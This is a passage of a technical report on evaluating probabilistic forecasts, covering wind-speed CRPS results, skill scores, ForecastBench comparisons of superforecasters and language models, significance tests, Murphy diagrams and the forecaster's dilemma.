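The mean CRPS combines calibration and sharpness in one number. The table gives it in metres per second for the same 5,136 hours, from May to November 2003.

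| Month | Persistence | Autoregressive | Regime-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| June | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| July | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| August | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| September | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| October | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| November | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| All months | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.97 |

(The paper's captions give the period as March to November, but 5,136 hours is exactly the 214 days from May to November.)

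The regime-switching method beat the autoregressive one in all seven months. If the two were equally good and the months independent, each month would be like a coin toss, and one named method would win all seven with probability (1/2)⁷ = 1/128. The probability that either method would win all seven is 1/64. This test does not account for the size of the differences, which ranged only from 0.13 to 0.17 m/s. The autoregressive method also had a lower CRPS than persistence every month. The paper's text describes November as an exception, but that is true only for the mean absolute error of the single-number forecasts, 1.54 against 1.51 m/s.

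A badly forecast front spoils the forecasts for several hours in a row, so the 5,136 hours are not independent trials. Gneiting and colleagues considered the results of different months independent for all practical purposes, which makes the seven monthly comparisons a more trustworthy test than thousands of hourly ones.

Because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error, the study also shows the benefit of forecasting a full distribution. The regime-switching method's point forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.34 m/s. Even the persistence distribution, the worst of the three, scored better, with a mean CRPS of 1.20 m/s.

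The diagnostics then showed specific faults. The PIT histogram for the autoregressive forecasts was hump-shaped, and the PIT values were correlated up to five hours apart, which suggests that the method ignored hour-to-hour changes in predictability. The regime-switching forecasts passed both checks, but their marginal calibration plot showed a fault at low speeds. They gave some probability to a wind speed of zero, whereas hourly averages below 1 m/s almost never occurred. The method used normal distributions that extended below zero and moved the probability of negative speeds to exactly zero. Spreading that probability over the positive speeds instead gave a small but consistent improvement.

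### Skill scores

A mean CRPS of 0.97 m/s means little to someone who doesn't know how variable the wind is. A *skill score* therefore expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

skill = (S_ref − S) / (S_ref − S_best),

where S is the forecaster's mean score, S_ref the reference's and S_best that of a perfect forecast. The Brier score and the CRPS of a perfect forecast are zero, so the formula becomes 1 − S/S_ref. With persistence as the reference, the regime-switching method has a skill of 19 percent and the autoregressive method 7 percent.

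A skill score depends on the reference forecast. The regime-switching method had the same CRPS in July and August, but its skill was 26 percent in July and 21 percent in August because persistence, the reference, did worse in July. When all systems forecast the same cases, though, a skill score ranks them in the same order as the mean score.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compare forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about future events, with a constant forecast of 50 percent. The constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, achieving 68 percent of the possible improvement over the constant forecast. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best language model on the list, scored 0.101 and achieved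 60 percent.

Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out in their 2007 paper. Suppose the reference is a climatological forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain, and an evaluator calculates the skill for each day and averages the results. The reference's Brier penalty is 0.49 on a wet day and 0.09 on a dry one. Dividing by these penalties makes a squared error on a dry day count 5.4 times as much as one on a wet day, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent maximizes expected skill by forecasting 7 percent. That forecast has an expected skill of 0.43, while an honest forecast of 30 percent would match the reference and have no skill.

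Murphy studied this kind of hedging in 1973 and found that the gain from it shrinks toward zero as the number of independent forecasts grows. If the evaluator adds up the penalties over many days before dividing, one day's outcome hardly changes the denominator. The table gives the best constant report for a forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 30 percent every day, when the days are independent.

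| Days added up before dividing | Best report | Expected skill from hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 25.7% | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 29.6% | 0.0001 |

Evaluators should therefore calculate skill from mean scores over a long period instead of averaging the skill of single days or small groups. The problem disappears if the reference gets the same penalty whatever happens. A constant forecast of 50 percent always has a Brier penalty of 0.25, so the skill score in the ForecastBench example is proper. Subtracting the reference's penalty instead of dividing by it is also safe, since the forecaster can't influence the amount subtracted.

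ForecastBench has since moved to a different scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and called it the *Brier Index*:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

The index gives a constant forecast of 50 percent a score of 50 and perfect foresight a score of 100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, wrongly described the index as strictly proper in its post. For a single question, the index equals 100 × (1 − |p − y|), which is a rescaled absolute error and therefore improper. After a reader noticed the error, the institute acknowledged it and published an addendum explaining why it does not affect the ranking. The benchmark averages the Brier scores over many questions before taking the square root, which leaves little to gain from hedging.

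### Forecasters who answered different questions

Competitors often haven't forecast the same cases. The problem is especially serious for language models, because new ones keep appearing and their training data may include the answers to last year's questions. ForecastBench issues 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are about data series, such as whether an expected inflation rate will have risen by a certain date, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The superforecasters answered one set in July 2024. GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025 and, according to Bastani and colleagues, shares no questions with them.

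The benchmark therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For the data questions it uses a *two-way fixed effects* model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's effect, a question's effect and noise. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.10 on the first question and 0.20 on the second, while forecaster B scores 0.30 on the second and 0.50 on the third. Their raw means are 0.15 and 0.40. B did worse by only 0.10 on the question they share, so the adjusted difference is 0.10, and the model attributes the rest of the raw gap to the third question being harder than the first.

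The whole comparison here rests on one question. If two forecasters have no questions in common, they are compared through others who answered some of the same questions as each of them, and errors accumulate along the way. The institute tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew the true abilities. The rank correlation between estimated and true ability was 0.91 with the adjustment and 0.64 with plain Brier scores.

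For the market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, points out in *The Copier Line* that anyone who submitted that price would have an adjusted score of zero, so the adjusted score measures improvement over the market. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Competitors could not copy the due-date price exactly because the price they were shown was ten days older. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the due-date price.

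The adjustment assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. Dominus estimates that when the market's penalty rises by one unit, the average competitor's rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Subtracting the full amount therefore favors anyone who happened to get hard questions. The effect on the superforecasters' score seems to be tiny, though, below 0.001.

Comparing published figures from different dates can mislead even more. The benchmark calculates each published figure by adding the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted score and converting the sum to the Brier Index. For the superforecasters in August 2026, the sum was −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. Their forecasts hadn't changed since April, when the index was 80.3, but the average question had become harder.

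### Parity or too little data?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a *p-value* of 0.41. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41 percent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

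A high p-value doesn't prove equality, since a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with outperformance, and warns that comparisons with people who forecast in 2024 grow less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single point in time while the machines kept improving. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

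Dominus instead tested whether each of 527 competitors beat the market price. The tests used the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a competitor's questions at random, with repeats, to see how much the mean score varies. Before any correction for the number of tests, 437 competitors were significantly worse than the market and only two, the Cassi system and the superforecasters, were significantly better. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level finds a false advantage 2.5 percent of the time, so if the 90 competitors that were not significantly worse were all exactly as good as the market, about two of them should appear to beat it by luck. After a standard correction, no competitor was significantly better than the market.

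Dominus still gives some weight to the uncorrected p-values of 0.004 for the Cassi system and 0.017 for the superforecasters, because others had singled out these two beforehand. This reason is weaker for Cassi, which the institute had named because it was already leading on much of the same data used in the test.

Comparing forecasters only on questions that both answered is simpler. The forecasting platform Metaculus does this in contests between teams of professional forecasters and AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals won by 20 points per question, a statistically significant margin. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

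### Testing a difference in mean scores

The standard test for two forecasters on the same cases is one that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each case t, take the difference between their scores,

d_t = S(F_t, y_t) − S(F′_t, y_t),

and let d̄ be its average over n cases. The test statistic is

z = √n · d̄ / σ̂.

If the two forecasters have the same expected score, z approximately follows N(0, 1) when n is large, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. A negative value favors F, because a lower score is better.

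Taking the difference between two forecasters' scores on each day removes the variation they share, such as the bad scores both get when the weather is unusual. If each forecaster's daily score has a variance of 1 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a variance of 0.2. If the forecasters were scored on two unrelated sets of days, the variance would be 2, and an evaluator would need ten times as many days for the same precision.

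The difficult part is σ̂, because the differences are often correlated in time. Diebold and Mariano estimated the variance for k-step-ahead forecasts as

σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₖ₋₁),

where γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences and γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart. At Stateline k is 2, so the formula includes the covariance between neighbouring hours. It stops there because the errors of ideal k-step-ahead forecasts are independent when they are k or more steps apart. Real competitors are rarely ideal, and the autoregressive wind forecasts had PIT values that were correlated over several hours. Many analysts therefore include more distant covariances with gradually decreasing weights.

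Ignoring the correlation can make a chance difference look significant. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring differences, 0.25 between those two steps apart, and halves with each further step. The correct variance is then three times γ̂₀. An analyst who used γ̂₀ alone might find z = 2.5 and a p-value of 0.01, when the right values are 1.44 and 0.15. The 5,136 hours would carry as much information as 1,712 independent ones.

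The test compares the forecasts as issued. Dimitriadis and Puke contrast it with Kenneth West's 1996 approach, which tests whether two models would forecast equally well if their parameters were known exactly. The results can differ because a detailed model may describe the economy better than a simple one and still forecast worse, since forecasters have to estimate its many parameters from limited data. A user choosing between forecasts needs the test of forecasts as issued, but an economist comparing theories may need West's.

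### Which forecaster is better today?

Two forecasters can have equal mean scores even though each does better under different conditions. Suppose one is better by 0.1 on calm days and the other by 0.1 on turbulent days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The average difference, which the Diebold–Mariano test assesses, is zero. But a user who can tell the evening before which kind of day is coming can do better than either forecaster by switching between them.

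Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a test for this in 2006. Its null hypothesis is that nothing known when the forecasts were issued helps predict which one will score better:

E[d_t | information at the time of the forecast] = 0.

The analyst chooses a few quantities known at that time, such as the latest score difference or a measure of current volatility, and multiplies each by d_t. If the hypothesis is true, all these products average zero. With Z̄ as the list of their averages and Ω̂ as their estimated covariance matrix, the statistic

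n Z̄ᵀ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are quantities. In the example, multiplying the difference by 1 before a turbulent day and by −1 before a calm one gives products that average 0.1 in size, so enough data will expose the pattern. Using the constant 1 as the only quantity gives a test of equal mean scores again.

Under the null hypothesis, the products for one-step-ahead forecasts are uncorrelated in time, so the correction for serial correlation isn't needed. The test's main weakness is that its result depends on which quantities the analyst tries. It can't find a pattern linked to a quantity the analyst left out, and each irrelevant quantity reduces its power.

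### Checking the scores every day

All the tests so far assume that the analyst fixes the number of cases in advance and tests once. But ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, and a weather service gets new scores every morning. Anyone who tests repeatedly and stops at the first significant result will find too many false differences. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm is about 19 percent, and it approaches certainty as the number of tests grows.

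Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel (2022) solved this problem for yes-or-no events with a betting argument like the one described at the start of this report. Suppose forecaster A says 50 percent every day, while B says either 80 or 20 percent. A's Brier penalty is always 0.25, while B's is 0.04 when the outcome B considered more likely happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. A's penalty minus B's is therefore 0.21 or −0.39. Someone who doubts that A is as good as B starts with £1 and multiplies it each day by one plus that difference, which is 1.21 or 0.61.

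If A is at least as good as B every day, the sceptic's money is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. The sceptic can therefore check every day and reject the hypothesis at the 5 percent level as soon as the money reaches £20. If B leans the right way on 80 percent of days, reaching £20 takes about 56 days on average. This guarantee holds without a large sample or any assumption about how the weather behaves.

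This hypothesis is strong, though, because it requires A to be at least as good as B on every occasion. Rejecting it shows only that B was better at some time, possibly long ago. Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas (2024) tested the weaker hypothesis that A has been at least as good on average. They also constructed *confidence sequences* for the average score difference so far. A 95 percent confidence sequence gives an interval after each outcome, with at least a 95 percent probability that all the intervals contain the true value. Their main results cover all bounded scores, and they developed other versions for unbounded ones. On any particular day, such an interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval because its guarantee holds however often one checks the results.

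### Testing calibration and discrimination separately

A significant difference in mean scores doesn't show whether the higher-ranked forecaster had better discrimination or better calibration. The score decomposition separates the two, and Dimitriadis and Puke developed tests of whether two forecasters have equal miscalibration or equal discrimination. The tests recalibrate each set of forecasts with a linear regression of the outcomes on the forecasts, then use a normal approximation like Diebold and Mariano's that allows for serial correlation.

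The normal approximation fails if the true miscalibration of both forecasters is zero. Estimated miscalibration can't be negative, so its estimates pile up just above zero. The final p-value therefore combines three tests:

p = min(1, max(p₊, 2 min(p₁, p₂))).

Here p₊ comes from the normal approximation, and p₁ and p₂ come from separate tests of whether each forecaster has zero miscalibration. The formula gives a small p-value only when there is strong evidence both that the forecasters differ and that at least one is miscalibrated. For example, if p₊ is 0.02 but p₁ and p₂ are 0.3 and 0.4, the result is 0.6. This makes the test cautious, but in simulations with 500 cases it still rejected more often than the Diebold–Mariano test when the forecasters differed in only one component. The Diebold–Mariano test compares total scores, and variation in the other component adds noise to them.

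One of their applications compares forecasts of the variance of daily returns on S&P 500 futures, over 3,617 days from 2008 to 2021. The HAR (heterogeneous autoregressive) model uses price movements within the day, averaged over the previous day, week and month. GARCH uses only daily returns. With x as the forecast variance and y as the variance calculated from the day's prices, the score is

y/x − log(y/x) − 1,

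which is zero when the forecast is exactly right.

| Model | Mean score | MCB | DSC | UNC | p-value of calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 | 0.001 |
| GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 | 0.991 |

HAR's mean score is significantly better than GARCH's at the 1 percent level, but HAR fails a calibration test that GARCH passes. The test, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969, checks whether the regression of outcomes on forecasts has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In the decomposition, HAR's miscalibration is large enough to detect but worsens its score by only 0.034, while its extra information improves the score by 0.781. Discarding every model that fails a calibration test would therefore leave GARCH, which has the worse mean score.

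Another application compares two surveys of US inflation expectations, one of professional forecasters and the other, by the University of Michigan, of randomly chosen consumers. The professionals had a lower mean squared error over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.284). The two surveys were about equally well calibrated. The professionals' forecasts discriminated significantly better between periods of higher and lower inflation (p = 0.037), and Dimitriadis and Puke could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers' forecasts did not discriminate at all.

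That result is plausible but not strong. Testing the score and both its components on the same data gives three chances of finding a significant difference. A simple correction for three tests requires a p-value below 0.017, and this one is 0.037. The sample also ends before the post-pandemic surge in inflation.

The same kind of test could be applied to the rain forecasts at Niamey, where a statistical correction seemed to lower the ensemble's discrimination from 0.044 to 0.030. The squared-error version is suitable because a rain probability is a forecast of the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1. But the study covers only 92 days, far fewer than the simulations used, so a difference of that size would probably be hard to confirm.

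### What this means for bank backtests

Bank supervisors judge value-at-risk forecasts mainly by the number of *breaches*, the days when the loss exceeded the forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke ran seven such *backtests* on forecasts for S&P 500 futures, including the 1 percent forecasts scored earlier. Some of these tests also check whether breaches cluster. The last column of the table shows each method's mean score minus its miscalibration, which is the score it would have had after the best linear recalibration in hindsight.

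| Method | Days with a breach | Mean quantile score | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 2.3% | 4.018 | 3.748 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 4.089 | 3.941 |
| Quantile of the last 250 days | 1.3% | 5.114 | 5.037 |

The supervisors' concern is legitimate. A bank that used HAR would have exceeded its stated loss on about 83 days instead of the expected 36, and would have held too little capital if the forecasts had determined it. But the historical quantile, which comes closest to the right number of breaches, scores much worse even after recalibration than HAR does without any. (The gap between HAR and GARCH is not significant here.)

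Recalibration can at least partly correct HAR's miscalibration because HAR's forecasts already distinguish high-risk days from quiet ones. The historical quantile lacks this information, and adjusting its level cannot add it. Dimitriadis and Puke also note that forecasts that barely change are easier to calibrate than forecasts that vary a lot over time, which helps explain why calibration rules can favor uninformative methods.

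A breach count can miss calibration errors. At the 5 percent level, losses breached the historical quantile on 5.2 percent of days, very close to the target, but the method failed a test of whether one breach makes another more likely the next day (p = 0.006). The other methods passed. Clustered breaches matter because several large losses in a row can exhaust a bank's capital much faster than the same losses spread over a year.

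Dimitriadis and Puke recommend judging value-at-risk forecasts on discrimination as well as calibration. A supervisor could keep the breach count as an alarm and ask the bank to recalibrate its model when the alarm is triggered. The supervisor could then use the mean quantile score to check that the bank doesn't replace the model with one that discriminates less well.

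## Can two proper scores rank the same forecasters differently?

Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose a river has a 10 percent chance of flooding each year. One forecaster always says 1 percent and another always says 25 percent. The table shows how much worse each scores on average than a forecaster who always says 10 percent.

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess logarithmic score |
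|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 25% | 0.0225 | 0.072 |

The 1 percent forecaster has the better Brier score and the 25 percent forecaster has the better logarithmic score. More data would not remove this difference in ranking, because these are expected scores, which the mean scores approach as the record grows. The Brier score depends on the distance from the true risk in percentage points, which is 9 for the first forecaster and 15 for the second. The logarithmic score, as described earlier, penalizes errors near zero more heavily, and 1 percent understates the risk tenfold while 25 percent overstates it only two and a half times.

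Propriety guarantees only that the true probability has the best expected score. A forecaster who said 10 percent would beat both of these forecasters under either rule, but propriety does not determine the order of two forecasters who are both wrong. This is also why the best inflation factor in the sea-level pressure study differed between the proper scores. Waghmare and Ziegel consider this unavoidable and conclude that an evaluator has to choose a score that suits the application.

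### When every proper score agrees

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions that together guarantee that all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way. One forecaster must know everything the other knows and more, both must use correctly specified models, and neither model may contain estimation error. This fits the earlier result that an ideal forecaster with more information ranks higher under every proper score.

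Two proper scores, the CRPS and the logarithmic score, ranked three forecasters in the same order in a simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026). Each forecaster made ideal use of its information, and the mean CRPS fell from 1.37 to 0.95 to 0.50 as the amount of information increased. The linear score, which is improper, gave first place to a pessimist who had the same information as the best forecaster but distorted it.

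If any of the three conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score, even when both forecasters are calibrated. Suppose hail falls on 10 percent of summer days. The first forecaster can recognize the 40 percent of days on which hail is impossible, and forecasts 0 percent on those days and 16.7 percent on the rest. The second can recognize the 5 percent of days on which the chance of hail is 50 percent, and forecasts 50 percent on those days and 7.9 percent on the rest. Each forecaster has information the other lacks.

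| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes safe days | 0.0833 | 0.270 |
| Recognizes dangerous days | 0.0816 | 0.297 |

Estimation error and wrong models can also make two proper scores rank the same forecasters differently. Patton simulated 10,000 daily stock returns with changing volatility and a long left tail, so that the largest losses were bigger than the largest gains. One forecaster fitted a normal distribution, which has the wrong shape, to the last 100 returns. The other used the empirical distribution of those 100 returns, which can take any shape but has more estimation error. The normal forecast had the better CRPS, but the empirical forecast scored better when Patton weighted the CRPS mostly towards large losses.

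Patton expects that, in practice, rankings will usually depend on which proper score is used. That seems right, since hardly anyone forecasts with a perfect model, and competing forecasters usually have some information of their own.

### The users behind a score

The reversal in the flood example is easier to understand if we consider users who act on the forecasts. Suppose a householder can pay θ to protect a cellar, and a flood causes a loss of 1 if the cellar is unprotected. Here θ is between 0 and 1 and is called the *cost-loss ratio*. Protection is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above θ, so the householder protects the cellar whenever the forecast p exceeds θ.

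This householder's regret is the extra loss compared with someone who knows in advance whether a flood will come. Protecting the cellar in a dry year gives a regret of θ. Leaving it unprotected before a flood gives a regret of 1 − θ, because the householder loses 1 instead of θ. In every other case the regret is zero. This regret is a proper score, called the *elementary score* for θ. It is not strictly proper, because the forecast affects it only through which side of θ it falls on.

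Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these regrets over all users. With w(θ) as the weight on users with cost-loss ratio θ, and a penalty of zero for a perfect forecast, the *Schervish representation* is

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ θ w(θ) dθ,
S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ.

Users with θ below p have wasted their money on protection if the year is dry, and users with θ above p have an unprotected cellar if there is a flood.

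For a smooth score, the representation follows from propriety in a few steps. A forecaster who believes q expects a penalty of q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0). This must be lowest at p = q, so its slope there is zero:

q S′(q, 1) + (1 − q) S′(q, 0) = 0.

Therefore S′(q, 0)/q equals −S′(q, 1)/(1 − q), and we call this common value w(q). It can't be negative, because raising the forecast never improves a proper score after a dry year. Integrating the two slopes gives the two formulas.

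The same relation gives the weights of any particular score. After a dry year the Brier penalty is p², which has slope 2p, so dividing by p gives w = 2 for every user. The logarithmic penalty is −log(1 − p), which has slope 1/(1 − p), so its weight is

w(θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)].

The logarithmic score gives users with cost–loss ratio θ a weight of 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which is 4 at θ = 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. The Brier score weights all users equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those whose cost of protection is either very small compared with the loss or nearly as large. The zero-one score puts all its weight on users with θ = 0.5.

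In the flood example, the two forecasts lead to different actions only for users with θ between 0.01 and 0.25. Those who follow the 1 percent forecast stay unprotected and have an expected regret of 0.1(1 − θ). Those who follow the 25 percent forecast protect themselves and have an expected regret of 0.9θ. The first regret exceeds the second by 0.1 − θ, so users below 0.10 are better off with the 25 percent forecast and users above 0.10 with the 1 percent forecast. With equal weights, the 1 percent forecaster wins because its total advantage among users above 0.10 is larger than its total disadvantage among users below 0.10. The logarithmic weights put more emphasis on users with small θ, and the 25 percent forecaster wins.

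*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) applies the representation to classifiers whose probabilities users cannot see, such as some language models behind a commercial interface. For each case, the method draws one threshold θ at random and checks only whether the hidden probability is above it. Twice the resulting regret equals the Brier score on average, but the estimate is noisier than one computed from the probabilities themselves.

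### Murphy diagrams and dominance

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose the weights can compare forecasters for all users at once. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, plot each forecaster's mean elementary score against θ and call the plot a *Murphy diagram*, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977. The area under a forecaster's curve is half the mean Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster *dominates* the second and scores at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, some proper scores rank the first forecaster higher and others rank the second higher.

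An evaluator can check dominance on data with a finite number of comparisons. Each curve is a straight line between neighbouring probabilities that the forecasters stated, because no user changes their action as θ varies between them. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the curves only at those probabilities, just before and just after any jump.

Ehm and colleagues compared two forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and one from a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The survey had the lower curve at every θ, so no proper score could have reversed the ranking on those data. But the survey's advantage was statistically clear only for small θ, and it came partly from news that the professionals had during the quarter and the model did not.

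Often neither of two forecasters dominates the other. Among ten artificial forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 events, Ehm and colleagues found dominance in only three of the 45 pairs. They also drew Murphy diagrams for the two inflation surveys discussed earlier, where θ is now the cost of an investment whose return is the quantity being forecast. The professionals did better at low values of θ and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts fitted the high inflation before 1992 better. The confidence bands for the difference included zero at every θ, so the curves may cross only by chance.

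Dominance can occur without Patton's conditions. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) derives conditions for forecasts of a mean that allow the forecasters to have different information and to be miscalibrated. But the method does not extend neatly to forecasts with three or more categories. Ehm and colleagues explain that the elementary scores then no longer form a family with a single parameter. There are so many that some lie arbitrarily close to any proper score, so no single curve can cover them all.

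### Choosing a score for a purpose

Crossing curves can help an evaluator find what to fix. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) examines Australian Bureau of Meteorology thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists had edited the output of an automated system. Their next-day forecasts were at least as good as the automated ones for most users, but worse for those who act at a probability between 22 and 29 percent. The meteorologists had regularly capped forecasts just below 30 percent to match a separate outlook, in which 30 percent marked the step from "possible" to "likely". The capping helped users with thresholds at or slightly above 30 percent and harmed those with thresholds just below it.

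An evaluator can use the same idea to build a score for warnings. The Australian outlook has three categories, separated at 9.5 and 29.5 percent. The elementary scores at those two thresholds depend on the forecast only through its category, so their sum can be used to compare an outlook fairly with a full probability forecast. Loveday and colleagues make such comparisons with the Fixed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) score, a proper score directly connected to values on the Murphy diagram.

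A popular alternative for warnings is the *critical success index*, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. It is improper for probability forecasts. Loveday and colleagues simulated an ideal forecaster whose probabilities never exceeded 50 percent, a second who halved those probabilities and a third who doubled them. At their best warning thresholds, all three had the same index, 0.214, because halving or doubling the probabilities only moves the threshold. Their Brier scores were 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125. The index can measure how well the forecasts separate stormy days from others, but not whether the probabilities match how often storms occur.

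For numerical quantities, the scale of the errors matters too. Suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C on calm days and 10 °C on an equal number of changeable days. Two forecasters issue normal distributions with the correct mean. The first states the correct standard deviation on changeable days but 0.5 °C on calm days. The second states the correct standard deviation on calm days but 8 °C on changeable days.

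| Forecaster's error | Excess CRPS | Excess logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| States half the spread on calm days | 0.023 °C | 0.40 |
| States four-fifths of the spread on changeable days | 0.031 °C | 0.03 |

The order reverses because the CRPS, as described earlier, gives more weight to uncertain days. A heating company whose costs rise with each degree of error may prefer the CRPS, while the logarithmic score is better for checking whether a model describes both kinds of weather well. Forecasts of a mean involve a similar choice. According to Patton, squared error is essentially the only suitable score that depends just on the difference between forecast and outcome, and the variance score used for HAR and GARCH in the previous section is the only one that depends just on their ratio.

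In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting argued that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should either announce the score in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or a quantile. Patton thinks naming the quantity is not enough, because many scores suit the same quantity and imperfect forecasters can rank differently under them. A forecaster who knows the score can also fit an imperfect model to it. Ehm and colleagues agree that organizers who pay forecasters should disclose the score. But a national weather service's users have very different costs, many of them unknown, and in such cases a Murphy diagram is more informative than any single score.

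### The forecaster's dilemma

People who care most about extreme events may want to evaluate forecasts only in the cases where one occurred. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, economists who had predicted it received a lot of attention. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) shows that this practice can discredit even the best possible forecaster.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which the outcome follows N(μ, 2/3), where μ is the predictable part and has variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster issues N(μ, 2/3), and the unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, N(0, 1). The extremist issues N(μ + 2.5, 2/3), which is always far too high. Lerch and colleagues scored the three forecasters on all the cases, and then only on those with an outcome above 1.64, the highest 5 percent.

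| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | Censored likelihood score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 | 2.205 |

The extremist ranks first when only the extreme cases are scored, because its false alarms on ordinary days are left out. In this setting an outcome of 2 usually owes more to luck than to the predictable part μ, which averages 0.67 in such cases. The perfect forecast is therefore centred 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is centred 1.17 too high.

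If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, a forecaster who believes the density g does best by stating a density proportional to w(y)g(y). For example, if only outcomes above 1.64 count, the best strategy is to claim every day that the outcome is certain to exceed 1.64. The critics in the earlier example, who give forecasts ten times as much attention when a crisis happens, create a milder version of the same incentive.

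The effect depends on how predictable the outcome is. If μ accounts for nearly all of the variation, the perfect forecaster still scores best, even on the extreme cases. Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is also safe, as in the calibration checks described earlier.

Weighted scores avoid the dilemma by emphasizing part of the outcome range while still counting every case. The threshold-weighted CRPS, here with all its weight on thresholds of 1.64 and above, still penalizes a forecaster who keeps predicting extremes on ordinary days. The *censored likelihood score*, which Diks and colleagues proposed in 2011, uses the logarithmic score when the outcome is above the threshold. Otherwise, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome below the threshold. Both scores rank the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last.

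Emphasizing the tail can make a score worse at distinguishing forecasters. The weighted CRPS hardly separates the perfect forecaster (0.018) from the unconditional one (0.019), whereas the ordinary CRPS separates them clearly. Because the weight is zero below the threshold, differences between forecasts there don't affect the weighted score. Lerch and colleagues compared a normal forecast with a heavier-tailed one and found that tests using the ordinary logarithmic score were often better at detecting the right forecast than tests using weighted scores, even when the weights focused on the tail.

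The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, helps explain why weighted scores are less suited to finding out which forecaster is right. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to the whole record, as the difference in total logarithmic score does. Weighted scores make most sense when errors in the tail matter more to the user.

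### When the top class was wrong

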